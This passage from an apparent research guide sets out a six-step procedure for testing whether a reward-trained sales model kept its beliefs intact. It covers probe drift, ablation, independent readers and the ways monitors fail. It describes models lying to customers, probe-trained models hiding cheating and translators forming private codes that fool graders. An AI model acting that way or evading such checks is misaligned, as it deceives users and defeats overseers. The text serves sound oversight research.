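| Distillation to the successor's pretraining | A collection of text that no model wrote or edited | A small comparison model trained without recycled text | Fit new probes on the successor | Which model wrote, rewrote or selected each document |
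| Learning during use, at each pause | One reference copy | A snapshot of the weights | Realign to the reference copy | The share of data that reward selected, and the actions that produced it |

Apart from the comparison model, most of this requires few resources. Storing one activation vector from each of 10,000 texts takes about 82 megabytes per layer if each vector has 4,096 numbers at two bytes per number. Duan found that a predictor using information available before an update could identify many of the probes most likely to fail, so it could help choose which probes to check when resources are limited.

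A company that keeps the weights and the texts can recompute any activation later. It can't reliably reconstruct which documents a model wrote or which honest answers a reward filtered out, so it has to record that information when the text is generated.

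## Testing whether the separation held

Suppose the phone company gives an outside tester its trained seller and claims that the sales reward never changed the model's beliefs. The company also supplies saved copies of the model, reference texts and labelled questions. The tester can check the claim in six steps, starting with exact checks on the training program and ending with tests of the beliefs the reward was most likely to distort. Before starting, the tester should decide how much change would count as a failure.

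### Step 1: Run a reward update and compare the weights

The tester runs the same training update twice from the same saved point, with the same data and random seed but different rewards. If the barrier works, the belief weights come out the same both times. This is more reliable than checking whether the weights moved at all, because many optimisers keep moving a weight in its recent direction even when its current gradient is zero. Rounding on graphics processors can vary between runs, so the tester should repeat the update with identical rewards to measure that noise. The test should cover several consecutive updates, because a leak may not show up in the first.

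Comparing different rewards can also expose a leak that a check for zero gradients would miss. Training programs often cap the total length of the gradient and scale down every part when the total exceeds the cap. Suppose the cap is 1, the prediction gradient has length 0.6 and the reward gradient, which affects other weights, has length 0.8. The total is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2} = 1$, so the program leaves both gradients unchanged. If a larger reward raises the second length to 2.4, the total becomes 2.47 and the program shrinks both gradients by about 60%. The reward now affects how fast the model learns facts, which can bias its beliefs even though no reward gradient reaches them. Capping the two gradients separately fixes this.

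Without the training program, the tester can only subtract the saved weights from the current ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reward training, lists a similar measurement as a sanity check on claims about training. If the company says it froze the bottom 20 layers, every difference in those layers should be zero. An ordinary language model with no barrier fails this step, and the tester uses the remaining steps to measure how much that mattered.

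### Step 2: Give both copies the same text

Next, the tester runs the reference texts through the saved and current models, with the same tokens and numerical precision, and compares the activations at each layer. Nabi's measure of drift is convenient because it needs no labels:

$$\text{drift}_\ell = 1 - \text{mean}_x \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{old}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{new}}(x)\big).$$

It is zero if every activation still points the same way. In layers that the company froze, it should be zero apart from rounding.

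The tester should also measure movement along the old probe's direction, separately for true and false statements, because drift in other directions doesn't show whether a belief changed. If both groups' scores rise by 2, the probe needs a new cutoff but ranks the statements as before. If only the false statements' scores rise by 2, the gap between the groups has narrowed and the probe has become less accurate. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found a uniform shift when a probe fitted on plain text was applied to the same sort of statement inside a chat, so it reports the gap between groups of statements instead of absolute scores.

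A company can collect these measurements during training to narrow down when a change happened. *What Broke & Why* suggests comparing the model with the original, checking general behaviour every 25 to 50 steps and activations at every saved checkpoint.

### Step 3: Apply the old probe, then a fresh one

The tester now applies the old probe to labelled texts that the company saved before training. The model's new answers are a poor substitute. In one run by Wong and colleagues, a penalty based on a probe prevented all visible cheating, so every alarm on the model's own answers was false. As the representation drifted, the probe's detection rate on saved examples of cheating fell from 89% to 48%. On the model's own answers, the probe seemed to improve because false alarms became rarer.

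The tester then fits a new probe to the current model, using the same examples and method as for the old probe. The table shows how to interpret the results together with the intervention in step 4. All the numbers are invented AUROCs, and the old probe scored 0.95 before training in every row.

| Old probe now | Fresh probe now | Changing the belief in step 4 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
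| 0.95 | 0.95 | Changes behaviour | The belief is intact and in use |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | Changes behaviour, using the new direction | The belief moved |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | No reliable direction to change | The belief is lost or no longer linearly readable |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | No effect, though it had one before training | The model probably no longer uses this representation |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | Changes behaviour, using the new direction | The old probe followed the expected answer, which is now the opposite of the truth |

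A fresh score of 0.62 doesn't establish that the model lost the fact. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones. The tester should try such a probe, and also ask the technician's question about water damage.

#### How large a change has to be

An AUROC from a limited number of examples has a sampling error. For a score $A$ with $n$ examples in each class, a standard approximation is

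$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n-1)(Q_1 + Q_2 - 2A^2)}{n^2}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

With $A = 0.88$ and $n = 250$, the standard error is about 0.016.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fresh probes on Mistral 7B scored 0.88 before training and 0.87 after it. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.023, and the 95% interval would run from a fall of 0.054 to a rise of 0.034. The fall of 0.01 could therefore be sampling error, but the result doesn't rule out a true fall of 0.05.

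Testing both models on the same texts reduces the error in the difference between their scores, because a sentence that is hard for one probe is usually hard for the other. If the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference drops to about 0.010. A fall of 0.01 is still only one standard error, and the tester would need nearly 1,000 examples per class to distinguish it from zero. The tester can estimate the error directly by resampling the texts with replacement many times and recomputing both scores each time. If the collection has ten rewordings of each fact, the tester should resample whole facts, because 250 sentences about 25 facts provide much less evidence than 250 sentences about different facts.

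#### What a fresh probe may have learned instead

A high score from a fresh probe can be falsely reassuring, because the probe may have learned something other than the belief during fitting. Suppose a dataset has equally many statements about two phones, and 80% of the statements about one phone are false, compared with 20% for the other. A probe that detects only which phone a statement mentions would get an AUROC of 0.80 without any information about what the model believes.

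Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns on its own. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. As a control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it could do only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's slightly higher accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

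For a belief probe, the tester can shuffle the real labels among sentences about the same phone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly shuffles labels among activations from the same position in a model's reasoning. In the phone example, a control probe could still score 0.80 by recognising the phone. A fresh probe that scores 0.94 on the real labels would then have a selectivity of 0.14.

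The probe may also depend on wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends fitting a classifier to the text alone and treating its score $F$ as a floor. If $S$ is the probe's score and $C$ the best score possible, the share of the remaining range that the probe covers is

$$U = \frac{S - F}{C - F}.$$

Garg applied this to the truth datasets of Marks and Tegmark. On statements that compare two numbers, short sequences of characters and words predicted the labels with 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy, so a probe could add almost nothing. But a text classifier fitted on those comparisons scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 0.97, which gives $U = 0.94$. Testing a fresh probe on a different subject from the one it was fitted on therefore gives much better evidence than testing it on the same subject.

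Other probes depend heavily on the wording or format of the text. *The Illusion of Intent* found that probes for malicious requests fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after telling words were removed. A score that far below 0.5 suggests that removing the words reversed the cue. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test responded mainly to the structured format of benchmark questions. The tester can guard against both problems by using pairs of examples that have the same words and format but differ in truth.

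Removing such cues statistically can also remove the difference being tested. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) separated three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance after they removed the effects of source, number of answer options and response length. Each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark, so removing the effect of source would have erased any real difference too. The dataset therefore couldn't show whether the model represents the three types differently.

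A final baseline is the same network with random weights. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a network with enough random features can make almost any smooth property of its input linearly readable. In the paper's simulation, an untrained network about 100 units wide was enough to recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly. If a probe works about as well on an untrained copy of the seller, its score is weak evidence of what the seller learned.

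### Step 4: Change the belief and observe behaviour

The tester can now check whether the model uses what the probe detects, for example by replacing the activations for "this phone leaks" with those for a matching sentence about a phone that doesn't leak, and then asking the technician's question. If the model stops recommending repairs for water damage, it was using the representation. The sales conversation would be a poor test, because a bluffing seller calls the phone waterproof whatever it believes. The tester should make the same replacement in the saved copy, because if it has no effect there, a lack of effect in the trained model can't show that training removed one.

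Adding the probe's direction to the activations and removing it are different tests, because a large push can affect behaviour through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. *a necessity check for linear safety probes* reports that pushing activations along a direction reliably changed refusals and sycophancy in several model families, but that removing the direction often didn't. In Gemma-2, removing a direction computed from average activations raised the refusal rate by three percentage points instead of lowering it. After a correction for unrelated variation in the activations, removal lowered the rate by 17 points.

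Even a successful removal may leave the information in place. To remove a unit direction $\hat w$, the tester computes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) did this in small networks that had learned tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Probes refitted after the removal recovered their original accuracy, in one case 0.988 compared with 0.987 before. This can happen when a network stores a fact $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. Deleting the first coordinate disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second. The network's behaviour may collapse or stay the same, depending on which coordinate it uses, and neither result shows whether the network needs the fact.

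Jiang's remedy is to keep fitting and removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, and to compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. On two of the three small-network tasks, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while removing the random sets eliminated at most 4%. The method is harder to apply to larger models. In pretrained models with up to 160 million parameters, only 4 of 16 attempts brought the probes down to chance, even after removing 256 directions. A tester working on a large language model should therefore report how well a newly trained probe still works after the removal.

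Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the parts of a truth probe separately. They used a sparse autoencoder to split Gemma-2-9B's activations into features while the model was instructed to answer falsely. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output depended on changed 13% to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Part of the gap arose because the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the output. On statements not used in the selection, the figures were 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. Almost all the changes were from "true" to "false", so the removal biased the model without making it more honest. A tester should predict the direction of the change in advance as well as count how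 many answers change.

### Step 5: Use readers kept out of training

If a probe's score helped set the reward, the tester needs interpretability tools that played no part in training, as Kokotajlo also demands. These tools should preferably differ from the original probe in data, layer and method. Fitting another probe on the same examples one layer higher isn't enough. The tester should also keep the new tools secret from whoever chooses which training run to release, so that their readings can't influence the choice.

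A probe that reads a different layer still has to be accurate at that layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes fitted on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, these probes ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, and they worked well on negated statements only in the middle layers.

Tools that translate activations into text also need an independent check. Dingeto trained such translators together with graders, which are networks that score the text by reconstructing the activation from it. In a synthetic setting, all five standard runs developed private codes, in which the text was false but the reconstruction depended on it. When a separately trained grader was used, the share of claims in these passages that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. A tester who relied on the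 original grader would have counted the false text as accurate.

#### Whether two readers fail together

Two readers are only worth more than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each misses 10% of lies. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If both actually miss 6%, the correlation between their misses is

$$\frac{0.06 - 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.56,$$

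and adding the second reader lowers the share of missed lies only from 10% to 6%. With 250 known lies, that is the difference between about 15 joint misses and 2 or 3, so the tester can detect it.

Comparing the directions of probes on the same activations gives an early warning if they are too similar to count as separate. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared truth probes from different domains using cosine similarity adjusted for how the activations vary. This similarity almost perfectly predicted how well a probe from one domain worked in another ($R^2 = 0.98$). Two probes whose adjusted cosine is close to 1 should therefore count as one reader, even if different people built them from different data.

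Readers can also fail in the same cases because their training examples share a flaw. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for three such flaws. One test used examples in the prompt to make false answers more likely than true ones. Another gave the model a character with a false private belief. In the third, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Every probe failed at least one test. A tester can run these tests on each candidate reader and choose readers that fail different ones.

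Readers that make different errors before training may still fail together during it, as Wong and colleagues found with language-model judges. To test for this, the tester can train a spare copy of the model against one reader and measure how much accuracy the others lose. If a held-out reader loses nearly as much as the reader used in training, it isn't an independent check on that kind of training.

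### Step 6: Check facts the reward gave a motive to deny

A model could pass all the earlier steps on capital cities and still have a false belief about the leak. The tester needs a list of facts that would have cost the seller money to admit, and a matching list of facts that made no difference to sales, such as the phone's weight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a held-out reader's score falls from 0.93 to 0.81 on the costly facts and from 0.94 to 0.92 on the neutral ones. The extra fall of 0.10 is evidence that the reward affected the model's beliefs about the costly facts, or how readable those beliefs are, since general drift should have affected both lists about equally. The extra fall could also come from what the sales conversations taught the model about phones. A comparison copy trained on the same conversations without the reward would help separate the two explanations.

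The test requires a saved model that had already learned the facts. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions the model answered correctly. The tester can filter questions the same way with the saved model.

The true and false statements should also appear under the same sales instructions. If all the true ones came from neutral conversations and all the false ones from sales conversations, a probe could separate them by detecting the instructions. Many of the eight published probes did badly when von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers under the same prompt, which told the model to play someone such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe that tracks the likelihood of an answer would be especially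 misleading here. The sales reward makes the false claim more likely, so the probe would indicate a changed belief even if only the model's statements had changed.

Probes fitted on plain facts may also be weakest in this setting. Ying and colleagues found that post-training moved the representation of sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, further from other kinds of truth and falsehood. Some of the labelled examples should therefore come from conversations where the seller had a reason to please the customer.

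Before trusting a clean result, the tester should check that the procedure can detect a false belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implants false facts in models through fine-tuning or a prompt, then applies truth probes. On multiple-choice questions, the probes often classified the implanted facts as true. In ordinary chats the results were harder to interpret, because the probes also gave high scores to false facts in the original model. The tester could similarly train a spare copy to believe that the phone is waterproof. Passing the six steps is weak evidence if they can't distinguish this copy from one that only says the phone is waterproof.

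*Believe It or Not* also repeated the readings while telling the model that someone had trained it on false facts and that it should scrutinise its beliefs. This weakened beliefs instilled by prompts more than those instilled by fine-tuning. If a reading about the leak changes under such an instruction, the seller may have been playing a role, while a reading that doesn't change fits a belief stored in the weights.

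### What a pass would establish

If a system passed all six tests, reward would not directly update its belief weights during training. The facts on the tester's lists would still be readable, and the system would still use them, including those that had cost sales. Readers with different weaknesses would agree about these facts. A company could reasonably keep using those readers for similar facts until the next round of training.

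Passing would be much weaker evidence about other beliefs. If the tester checks 250 facts and finds none changed, the true rate of change could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to facts chosen in the same way. The lists also leave out the seller's judgements about particular customers, which have no settled answers. The seller might also recognise the test and think differently in real conversations.

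The tests also don't close the routes through plans and later observations. The seller could pass every test and still lie to customers, because separating beliefs from rewards keeps a lie detectable but doesn't remove the reward for telling it.
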